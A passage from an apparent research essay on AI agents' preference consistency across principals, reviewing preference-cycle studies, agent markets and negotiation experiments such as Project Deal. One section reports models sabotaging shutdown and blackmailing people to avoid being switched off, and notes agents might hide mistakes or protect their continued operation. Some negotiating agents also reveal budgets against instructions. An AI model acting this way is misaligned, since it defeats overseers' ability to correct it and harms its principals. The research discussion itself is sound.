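If the principals rank the options alike and notice when they do badly, the agent becomes consistent as a by-product of serving each of them well. Ana, Ben and Cleo all valued A at $10, B at $7 and C at $4, so a developer that minimises L will have the model choose the more valuable item for each of them, which also removes the cycle.

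The developer may still not find the correction worthwhile. Suppose only one in ten principals in Cleo's position notices the $7 loss, and the developer refunds those who do. Each such task then costs the developer 70 cents on average, so a $500,000 retraining would pay for itself only after about 714,000 such tasks.

If the principals are indifferent between hotels A, B and C, L is the same whichever hotel the agent chooses from each pair, so a cycle can last forever. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs, and two of them are cycles. If training settled each pair independently, as if by a coin toss, the model would have a one in four chance of ending up with a cycle, and the developer would have no reason to look for it.

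The developer is in the same position when principals suffer real losses they cannot detect. A guest at Hotel A who would have been happier at B never sees B, so w is zero for that task. Dora and Emil also could not tell that they had lost $20 to the ticket dealer, because each got a better price than the limit they had set and neither knew about the other.

The sum changes if buyers pay for the way choices fit together. Suppose a company uses the agent in ten branches to choose between two cleaning firms, which are equally good for every branch. Head office spends $200 a year on administration for each firm it deals with, so it would rather have one than two. A developer that wants to keep this customer has to consider the ten choices together, and its total becomes

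L = w₁ℓ₁(c₁) + … + wₙℓₙ(cₙ) + λD(c₁, …, cₙ),

where D measures disagreement among the choices and λ is the cost to the developer of each unit of it. A lender that must treat similar applicants alike would create a similar term. If λ is large enough, some principals will get a worse choice for the sake of uniformity, such as a branch that would have been better off with the other cleaning firm.

This extra term need not produce coherence, because a predictable agent can have cyclic preferences. An agent that always books the first hotel on the list is predictable, but if the lists read "A, B", "B, C" and "C, A", it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. A buyer who only checked that customers choosing between the same two hotels got the same answer would also be satisfied with a model that had a fixed cycle in its preferences. To remove the cycle, someone has to care whether choices from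 different pairs are consistent with each other. The buyer most likely to care is one that pays for all the trades itself, as a company would if Ana, Ben and Cleo were three of its departments.

Competition between developers can raise each w, because customers who can switch easily pass on more of their losses, but it doesn't by itself add a term that links the tasks. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) leave open how competition affects which agents companies build. They point out that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have, since one type may do well by exploiting another. If agents that look for cyclic choices to exploit became common, the losses from those choices would grow, and more customers might notice them. The losses would still reach the developer one task at a time unless a single customer bore several of them.

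### One set of weights for every task

A developer adjusts a single set of weights and can't set each choice separately, so a change it makes for one task can affect the others. Those effects can make the agent more or less consistent.

Suppose a model ranks three hotels in the order A, B, C. Guests who could have stayed at C complain that A has become noisy, so the developer trains the model to choose C over A. If the training affects every choice that involves A, the model will also choose B over A, giving the ranking B, C, A. If it affects only the pair in the complaints, the model will still choose A over B and B over C, but will now choose C over A. Either change deals with the complaints, but the narrower one creates a cycle.

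On balance, sharing weights may well make a model more consistent. A single scale of quality is a compact way to get many pairs right, and a model that has learnt one can apply it to new pairs. But doing so reduces the developer's total loss only if the new pairs matter to someone. Bales notes that developers apply their effort in a training environment, so approximate consistency is most likely in situations that resemble it.

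Because a model's contexts share weights, customers and deployers also keep or drop the model as a whole. If one model finds rooms $4 cheaper than its rival but wastes 50 cents a booking on inconsistent choices, customers will be right to prefer it, and the inconsistency will spread along with the savings. Gus can go broke without Fay going broke too, because each has their own wealth, but no single context of a model can go broke on its own.

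Copies of one agent also make the same mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not cancel out across the economy as independent errors would. This could make a bad choice easier to correct, because a thousand identical complaints are hard to miss. But uniform choices can also fail all at once. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), rational investors all reach the same conclusion and buy the same well-diversified portfolio, so one unforeseen change can ruin them all. Irrational investors each put everything into a random asset, and a few of them survive whatever happens. If a single model advised ten thousand savers, each might be right to follow its advice, but an insurer that had to compensate all of them at once might prefer the advice to vary.

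### Whether retraining is a loss to the agent

If developers retrain or retire models that choose badly, the agent might itself be worse off for its inconsistency. That depends on what, if anything, it wants. A model that wanted particular outcomes would lose if its replacement pursued different ones, as in Bales's case of the successor, but one that wanted its principals to do well would gain from being corrected. An agent that exists only within a single context ends with its session whether or not the model is retrained, and retraining cannot frustrate a model that has no preferences.

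Some models have acted as if being switched off were bad for them. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

Whether the prospect of replacement improves an agent's work is a separate question. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that a promise or threat is a real incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. Su gave language models 60 tasks, with and without a message that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. With a cheap model and a limited budget, the success rate was 90% without the message and 87% with it, a difference well within chance. When Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowed retries, the models solved every task with either prompt. This is weak evidence that the threat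 doesn't improve performance, since nearly all the failures were in one group of 15 scheduling tasks and there was little room for improvement elsewhere. Su also could not carry out the threat.

Su's theory sets out when losing future pay would deter an agent from slacking. Suppose an agent gets 6 in each period from working hard, or 8 from slacking once and nothing afterwards. Working hard is better if the agent values each period at least a quarter as much as the one before, because the threshold is (8 − 6)/8. This assumes that slacking always ends the pay and honest work never does. The agent must also last long enough to have future pay to lose, so the threat has little effect on an agent that exists for one session and keeps no memory.

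Even an agent that minded being retired would have reason to become coherent only if developers retired models for incoherence. If developers based the decision on total complaints, the agent would only need to avoid complaints in each task, which it could do by serving its principals better or by hiding its mistakes from them. Su adds that an agent for which continued operation is valuable may learn to protect it, which would make the agent harder to correct.

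### Agents with their own money

In some systems, agents lose their own wealth when they make bad decisions. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built one from language models in *Economy of Minds*, adapting a design that Eric Baum published in the 1990s. Their agents all run on the same model with fixed weights, but have different prompts that determine when they act and what they do. Each agent has some wealth and a fixed bid.

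At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions for acting are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first, and collects any reward that the task yields. Suppose three agents solve a problem worth $10:

| Agent | Bid it pays | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | $2 to the house | $5 from the solver | $3 |
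| Solver | $5 to the planner | $8 from the checker | $3 |
| Checker | $8 to the solver | $10 reward | $2 |

The planner never sees the reward, but it earns money because it leaves the problem in a state that the solver will pay to take over. A checker that bid $11 would lose a dollar each time and eventually go bankrupt. Agents also pay a regular rent, so those that never win an auction run out of money too. The system deletes agents whose wealth falls below zero and adds new ones, either by varying a rich agent's prompt or by amending a failed agent's. The first time a new agent can act, it bids slightly more than the best competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. It keeps that bid permanently. Qi and colleagues also tried other rules, such as bids that rose and fell with an agent's wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

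Their selection theorem concerns a situation x that keeps recurring. Let V\*(x) be the most that any suitable agent can expect to earn by acting in x, counting both the reward and the next agent's bid. Let β(x) be the highest bid among the agents that go on winning there for ever. Then, with probability one,

V\*(x) − ε ≤ β(x) ≤ V\*(x),

where ε is the largest margin by which a newcomer can outbid the others. An agent that bids more than it earns goes bankrupt, which gives the upper limit. If the surviving bids were too low, a good newcomer could outbid them, still make a profit and have some chance of lasting, which gives the lower one. The theorem assumes that payoffs in x do not drift over time and that good newcomers keep arriving.

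The experimental results are more mixed than the headline figures. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs started at 15.9% correct and reached 57.0% in the best run, but averaged 43.9% across runs. A single unrestricted agent scored 51.9%. On questions about company filings, the market averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%. The market's average fell to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% when Qi and colleagues stopped varying the successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped introducing amended ones. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the turnover of agents and less from the bidding.

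The theorem establishes that surviving bids become accurate, not that the agents' choices fit one ranking. Suppose three agents of this kind handle the hotel bookings, one for each pair of hotels. If all three customers are content and pay the same reward, all three agents stay solvent and the cycle continues. If the customer who got C over A is disappointed and pays less, the agent that chose C may go bankrupt, and a newcomer that chooses A may replace it. The economy thus corrects the same errors as a developer that adds up separate losses.

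This kind of selection also doesn't favour an agent that covers many tasks. When Qi and colleagues let a generalist with access to every tool compete on the financial questions, the number of generalists rose briefly and then fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The model's weights never change, so every bankrupt agent's replacement runs on the same model. Selection can change the prompts and the bids, but not any preferences that come from the weights.

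If an agent with its own separate wealth had to pay for the trades, it would lose money by behaving inconsistently across tasks. The agent itself would have lost the $20 that went to the ticket dealer. In *Economy of Minds*, the accounts contain only bids, rewards and rent, so an agent loses nothing when its principals trade badly unless its reward reflects their losses.

Outside an experiment, AI agents would need a legal basis for owning property. Hadfield and Koh discuss making them legal persons, with assets in their own names that a court could seize to pay damages. Such an agent would have a reason to notice that it valued the same ticket at $40 in one session and $60 in another. But it could profit from the difference by buying Dora's ticket for $40, selling it to Emil for $60 and keeping the $20 that had gone to the dealer. Its own trading would then be consistent, but Dora and Emil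 would be no better off.

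## Tests of whether a model's choices agree across separate requests

Researchers can look for cyclic choices without waiting for customers to lose money. They ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh context, so its answers are like choices made for unconnected principals. Goldstein predicted from theory that such choices would form cycles but could not say how common they would be.

These tests do not measure losses, because nobody in them owns the options, is harmed by a bad choice or complains about one. Most also measure the model's own preferences, whereas a booking agent should follow the customer's. The results therefore apply best to decisions that a customer leaves to the agent, such as choosing between two rooms that fit the instructions equally well.

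### Fitting one scale to many choices

Most of this work follows the method Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

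They then fitted a scale to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and its utility on any one occasion is a random draw around the average. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages one unit more than y and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. To test the scale, researchers leave some pairs out of the fitting and check how often it predicts the winner. This is its *held-out accuracy*.

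Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models and found that the scale predicted larger models' choices better. The largest models' choices formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. The value these models put on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. The claim that coherence grows with model size comes mainly from these results.

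Averaging over the two orders can hide differences that customers would notice. Suppose a model always picks the hotel listed first. Across the two orders, it picks A and B equally often, so it is recorded as indifferent. But each customer's request lists the hotels in only one order, so two customers with the same wishes can get different hotels because their lists were ordered differently.

### Whether more capable models choose more consistently

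In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 models carry out the task it picked, so that its choices had consequences. In one experiment, the models chose among 200 questions, most of them from Quora. Models that scored higher on an index of general capability tended to make fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A (correlation −0.67).

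Part of this trend came from models that favoured one position in the list. Without the six that did so most strongly, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could be chance with 14 models. In a similar experiment with workplace tasks, the correlation after the same kind of exclusion was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is right for a customer, but a deployer might care about the cause, because it can counter position bias without retraining the model by asking twice with the order reversed.

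Consistency also doesn't necessarily help the customer. When Wang and colleagues offered models a longer and a shorter version of the same job, the more capable models were more inclined to avoid tedious work. A customer who needs 160 temperatures converted doesn't benefit from an agent that consistently prefers to convert 80.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that models become more coherent as they become more capable. They tested whether a model's choices stay consistent when the details of an option change. Suppose a model picks Hotel A over Hotel B when A has a guest rating of 8, but picks B when A's rating is 9. If it also prefers A with a rating of 9 to A with a rating of 8, its preferences form a cycle.

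Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write seven versions of each, from worst to best. They checked these sets of versions and kept 100. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing the win rates of one set's versions against one statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell as the version improved.

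| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning (text in which the model works through a question before answering). Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

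A curve fails the test if it dips even slightly at any point, but passes if it stays at zero throughout, so a model can do well by ignoring the differences between versions. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the ladders. Its curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini is stronger evidence, because Mini's curves also lay closer to a steadily rising line, but it covers only one family of models. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small one more coherent.

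They also found that GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 99.4% of the time when it saw them side by side. Its failures appeared when it compared each version separately with something else. A customer who asks about both versions in one request will therefore nearly always get the better one, but two customers who each ask the model to compare a different version with the same alternative can get inconsistent choices.

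These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Mazeika and Wang tested whether choices among a fixed set of options are consistent with each other, and more capable models did better. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether choices stay consistent when the options change, and found that consistency did not steadily improve with scale. Customers bring new options all the time, so this second, harder test is closer to an agent's work.

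*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the four axioms behind expected utility theory. In most comparisons, models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, though GLM-4.5 did worse. Tests with reasoning switched off may therefore overstate how inconsistent a working agent would be. But reasoning can make choices agree across separate sessions only if it leads the agent to the same standard each time.

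### One noisy ranking or several rankings

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a few cycles could be due to chance. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) points out that *transitivity*, the rule that cycles violate, is all-or-nothing. Researchers need a version that applies to probabilities. Let p(A,B) be the probability that the model chooses A over B, and suppose that p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half.

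- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least one half.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the weak condition requires it to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 80%. A model that gives each option one fixed score and adds independent random noise of the same kind to every score satisfies both.

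Chawla and colleagues tested the strong condition before they fitted their mixture of rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. Each type had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for one ranking with such noise to produce. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

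In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Taste is not the only cause, because models also gave inconsistent answers to factual questions. Some of the rankings that best explained DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers put Denver third among the 50 cities, while another put it forty-first. So an agent could treat two customers differently because it is confused about a fact.

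Chawla and colleagues go too far when they say their result also rules out the scale that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that scale allows the noise to differ from one option to the next. Suppose Hotels A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The spread is 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C, because the model is very unsure about C. The formula then gives A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74%. The strong condition requires at least 92% for the last pair, so these choices violate it even though they come from a single ranking. But no set of spreads could produce the choices among the athlete, executive and old woman, because those violate the weak condition. The clearest evidence against a single ranking is therefore a cycle in the model's majority choices.

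Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the weak condition on moral principles. They showed five models two short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each described act broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

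Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) satisfied the weak condition. Only 8 (13%) fit a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

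Only 13 of the sets (22%) fitted a mixture of rankings. Fitting a mixture is a separate requirement from the weak condition. Goldstein's table of rankings is a mixture by construction but produces a cycle, so it fails the weak condition. A model that always chose A over B and B over C, but chose A over C only half the time, would satisfy the weak condition but could not be drawing on a mixture, because every ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

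The 22% figure need not contradict the success that Chawla and colleagues had with mixtures. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, and a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking while still fitting imperfectly. The two groups also treated wording and order differently. Wasson and colleagues tested each set by itself, while Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to the combined answers from several wordings and both orders.

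Averaging can make choices look more orderly than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture condition, including Gemini, although none of its separate sets fitted a mixture. Averaging pulls probabilities towards 50%, and a model that chose at random in every pair would fit a mixture perfectly, since it would behave as if each ranking were as likely as its reverse. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. A developer that reviewed only a model's average choices might see a stable ranking that the model had not followed in any customer's request.

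### The same wishes in different requests

Two tests come closer to commercial work. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what a user wanted and asked about prices for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The description stayed the same across requests, so the model was in effect serving a series of customers with identical wishes.

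One test compares two ways of getting the same information from a model. Suppose Room X costs $150 and Room Y costs $200. When asked about each room separately, the model answers that the user would pay up to $180 for X and $260 for Y. The user would then gain $30 from X and $60 from Y, so Y is better by $30. When asked directly how much Y's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the model should answer that the price could rise by $30. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $10, it has switched to preferring X.

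Ford and colleagues asked each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 300 questions, 15 times each. For every model, they could reject the hypothesis that a single set of values produced the answers, even after allowing for random variation. For flights and apartments, the best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price. For hotels, the difference was 18.9% to 44.9%, but the hotel test used only three rooms and a different arrangement of questions, so it does not establish that hotels are harder for models to price.

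The two ways of asking reliably favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. If two deployers built the same model into software that asked in different ways, customers with identical wishes would sometimes get different rooms. Unless they were indifferent, at least one would get the room they liked less. Ford and colleagues could not tell which customer that would be, because they asked no real customers. In the other comparisons, the pricing errors would not clearly change the choice of room, but they could still cost money in a negotiation. An agent that overestimates by $30 what its customer would pay may accept a price $30 higher than it needed to.

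They also checked whether the model's price differences added up. The price difference between two offers should be the same whether the model compares them directly or through a third offer. When it isn't, a dealer could in some cases make money by taking customers through a cycle of trades among the three. Between 6.2% and 68.8% of these checks failed, although the gaps were generally smaller than those between the two ways of asking. The failure rate is a poor guide to the size of the gaps, since Qwen 3.6 27B failed least often but had the largest misfit for hotels, probably because its answers varied too much for 15 repetitions to give precise averages.

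*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices changed with the task they were doing, which also varies when different deployers use one model. Five models compared countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no surrounding task. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between pairs of settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B's least often, in 15 of 60.

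Some of these differences make sense, since a video blogger and a news editor may reasonably want different answers about which country has "better vibes". But a country's life expectancy does not depend on who is writing about it, and Claude's choices about life expectancy changed in six of ten comparisons. Claude's sensitivity to the setting also complicates the link between capability and consistency. A more capable model may rank options more consistently within one setting but adapt more when the setting changes, though a sample of five models can only suggest this.

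Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the *Utility Engineering* method with 50 outcomes. The broad order of categories held across settings, but close options within a category often changed places. The model's exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region it treated as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. An agent with a dependable broad order will not book a hostel for someone who wants luxury, but customers mostly leave it to decide between close options, where the order was least stable.

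### Whether a measured ranking affects the model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model does better work for outcomes it ranks highly. If it does not, the prospect of losing those outcomes may give it little reason to become consistent. Zhou and Ackerman fitted preference scales to seven models' choices among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

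They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate Chinese into English, as entries in a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome the model ranked high and the other for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

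The judges could tell when one entry was better than another. Entries written with an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. Entries written by the model when told it was "world-class" won 61.2% of comparisons with those written when it was told it was "skilled". What an entry would fund could also matter, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

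These results call for caution because the sponsor was imaginary and most of the outcomes were lives saved, for people of one religion or nationality or for one species of animal. A model might rank one group above another and still rate both as worth its full effort. Still, if a ranking predicts 94% of a model's choices but makes no visible difference to how well the model works, it is weak evidence that the model would change its behaviour to get what it ranks high. The instruction to try hard worked without appealing to the model's ranking, and a principal can give it without knowing what the model prefers.

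A high coherence score also doesn't show how the model became consistent. It might have learnt a common ranking from its training text, or its developer might have trained it to apply one standard of quality. Wang and colleagues found several preferences with no obvious source in training, but had no access to the models as they were before developers trained them as assistants. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates a model's mistaken beliefs from its misaligned preferences, but describes behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it. To find out whether customers' losses had led a developer to make its model more consistent, researchers would have to compare the model's choices before and after the developer acted on those losses.

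## Experiments in which agents trade on people's behalf

To see who loses when an agent chooses badly, researchers have to let agents buy, sell and bargain for someone, because nobody loses anything when a model is only asked which of two hotels it prefers. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, but only one used real goods that belonged to real people.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees who volunteered from the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each participant then got $100 to spend and a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and the participants could not step in once trading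 began.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after they had answered a survey about all four results.

The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Each participant received the $100 as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold, so a bad deal in this market cost them money. Haiku traded only in the other three markets, where deals cost nobody anything, so the losses of the people it represented were hypothetical.

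In the clearest example, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. If both sales had counted, using Haiku instead of Opus would have cost the seller $27 and saved the buyer $27.

The average differences were smaller. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus acting for the seller in one and another model in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Anthropic also analysed all 782 deals in the four markets together, controlling for which model acted on each side, and found that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. The analysis may overstate how well Opus bargains, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

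The employees traded with each other directly, without a middleman like the ticket dealer between Dora and Emil, so these price differences only moved money from one employee to another. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. A missed deal can hurt both sides, because the item stays with someone who wants it less than the would-be buyer does.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus's deals, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold in the Opus market higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku market higher.

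The ranking is weaker evidence than the ratings. A split of 17 to 11 could easily come from people choosing at random, but it could also arise if most people in general prefer what Opus gets them. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to agree for the usual statistical test to rule out chance. Participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might sensibly prefer the market in which they got the book they wanted, even if they paid $3 more for it. Still, they could compare all four results, whereas a customer normally sees only one.

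One agent in the real market made a mistake that was easy to spot when it bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. The interviews were short and did not always produce much detail, and the agents could not ask for more.

Participants' instructions also made little difference to the result. Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. Buyers who had given the same instruction did not pay less. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more, and in a commercial service the deployer often makes that choice.

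The comparison of Haiku with Opus shows that principals can miss a difference in outcome. It does not show that either model is inconsistent, because a customer with a weaker model is getting a weaker product. The two all-Opus markets come closer to a test of consistency, since the model, people, goods and instructions were the same in both. If Opus had sold the bike for $65 in one and $50 in the other, no difference in the seller would have explained the gap. In its main account, Anthropic uses both markets to estimate what each item usually sells for, but does not report price differences between them. Such differences would still need careful interpretation, because agents took turns in random order and an item could have attracted different buyers in each market.

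### Haggling in simulated markets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested nine models in negotiations over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents had the list price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the product's wholesale cost. No money changed hands, so the losses are what a buyer or seller would have suffered if the deals had been real.

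As in Project Deal, the side with the weaker model usually got a worse price. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained for both sides, replacing the buyer's agent with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller's agent lowered it by 7% to 14%. Zhu and colleagues describe the second result as the seller earning up to 14% less, but that figure is the drop in price, and profit would drop by more. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

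Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. When the budget was 20% above the list price, several models sometimes paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. A principal could detect either mistake by comparing the bill with the budget or the list price.

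A buyer would find it harder to notice that the agent never asked for a discount. Every buyer's agent had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but the average discount tended to fall as the budget rose, with a difference of nearly 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Agents with plenty to spend tended to accept the seller's first offer within budget. If two customers want the same $1,000 laptop, and one has $900 to spend and the other $1,200, the first may pay $900 and the second $980, and both will think they got a bargain.

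Of the results from the negotiation experiments, this one comes closest to unexplained inconsistency, because the same model follows the same instruction less well for one principal than for another. The budgets explain part of the gap. An agent with $900 needs a discount of at least 10% to buy a $1,000 laptop without overspending, whereas an agent with $1,200 can pay full price. But the seller would have accepted $900 from either customer, and the customer with $1,200 did not ask to pay more.

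### Position, ratings and nudges

Most shopping involves choosing from a list instead of haggling. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked an agent to buy something suitable for a typical person, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The product details came from Amazon, but nobody paid for or received anything.

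A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight otherwise identical products about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. If position had no effect, it would choose each 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the top row, but preferred the two middle columns. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page.

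If the products are identical, an agent swayed by position doesn't harm the customer, but it does harm a third party, the seller whose product is in the bottom corner. Customers also lose when position or carelessness leads the agent to choose a worse product. In one test, one listing was slightly cheaper than others that were otherwise the same, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Two customers with the same request could therefore pay different prices for the same thing. In another test, one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Customers could find these errors by looking at the shop's page, but most people who delegate their shopping do so to avoid that work.

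Sellers can also exploit an agent's habits without leading it through a cycle of trades. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. In a quarter of the trials, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases. The seller gained at the expense of other sellers, and perhaps of customers who would have been happier with a rival's product.

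*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two products in a test shop. Some products carried a nudge, such as the line "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that experts recommended the product. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

None of these cues changed people's choices much. A nudge made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a higher rating made them about 5 points more likely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating changed the probability of choosing a product by roughly 30 to 80 points. When the two products had the same rating and price, a nudge raised Claude Sonnet 4's probability of choosing a product by 56 points.

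Some of these large effects can make an agent's choices more consistent, though Cherep and colleagues treat them all as biases. An agent that always buys the cheaper of two equally rated products treats its customers more alike than a person swayed by the picture on the box. Cherep and colleagues object to relying on ratings because ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so an agent that relies on them may be consistently wrong. Order effects are better evidence of inconsistency, because the customer has no reason to care which product the agent saw first. Seeing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 points more likely to choose it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely.

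The agents also reacted strongly to short descriptions of the customer. When told that the user was on a tight budget, they chose mainly on price, even when this meant giving up a much better rating. When told that the user distrusted experts, they largely ignored the nudges. Cherep and colleagues liken these descriptions to switches. If two customers want nearly the same thing but only one mentions money, the agent may buy that customer the cheapest product and the other the best-rated one. Their instructions explain some difference in treatment, but perhaps not one this large.

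### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

A customer can check the price of a laptop, but may be unable to judge a car repair even after paying for it. The car may run even if the mechanic replaced a part that was fine or charged for a part that was never installed. Economists call such services credence goods.

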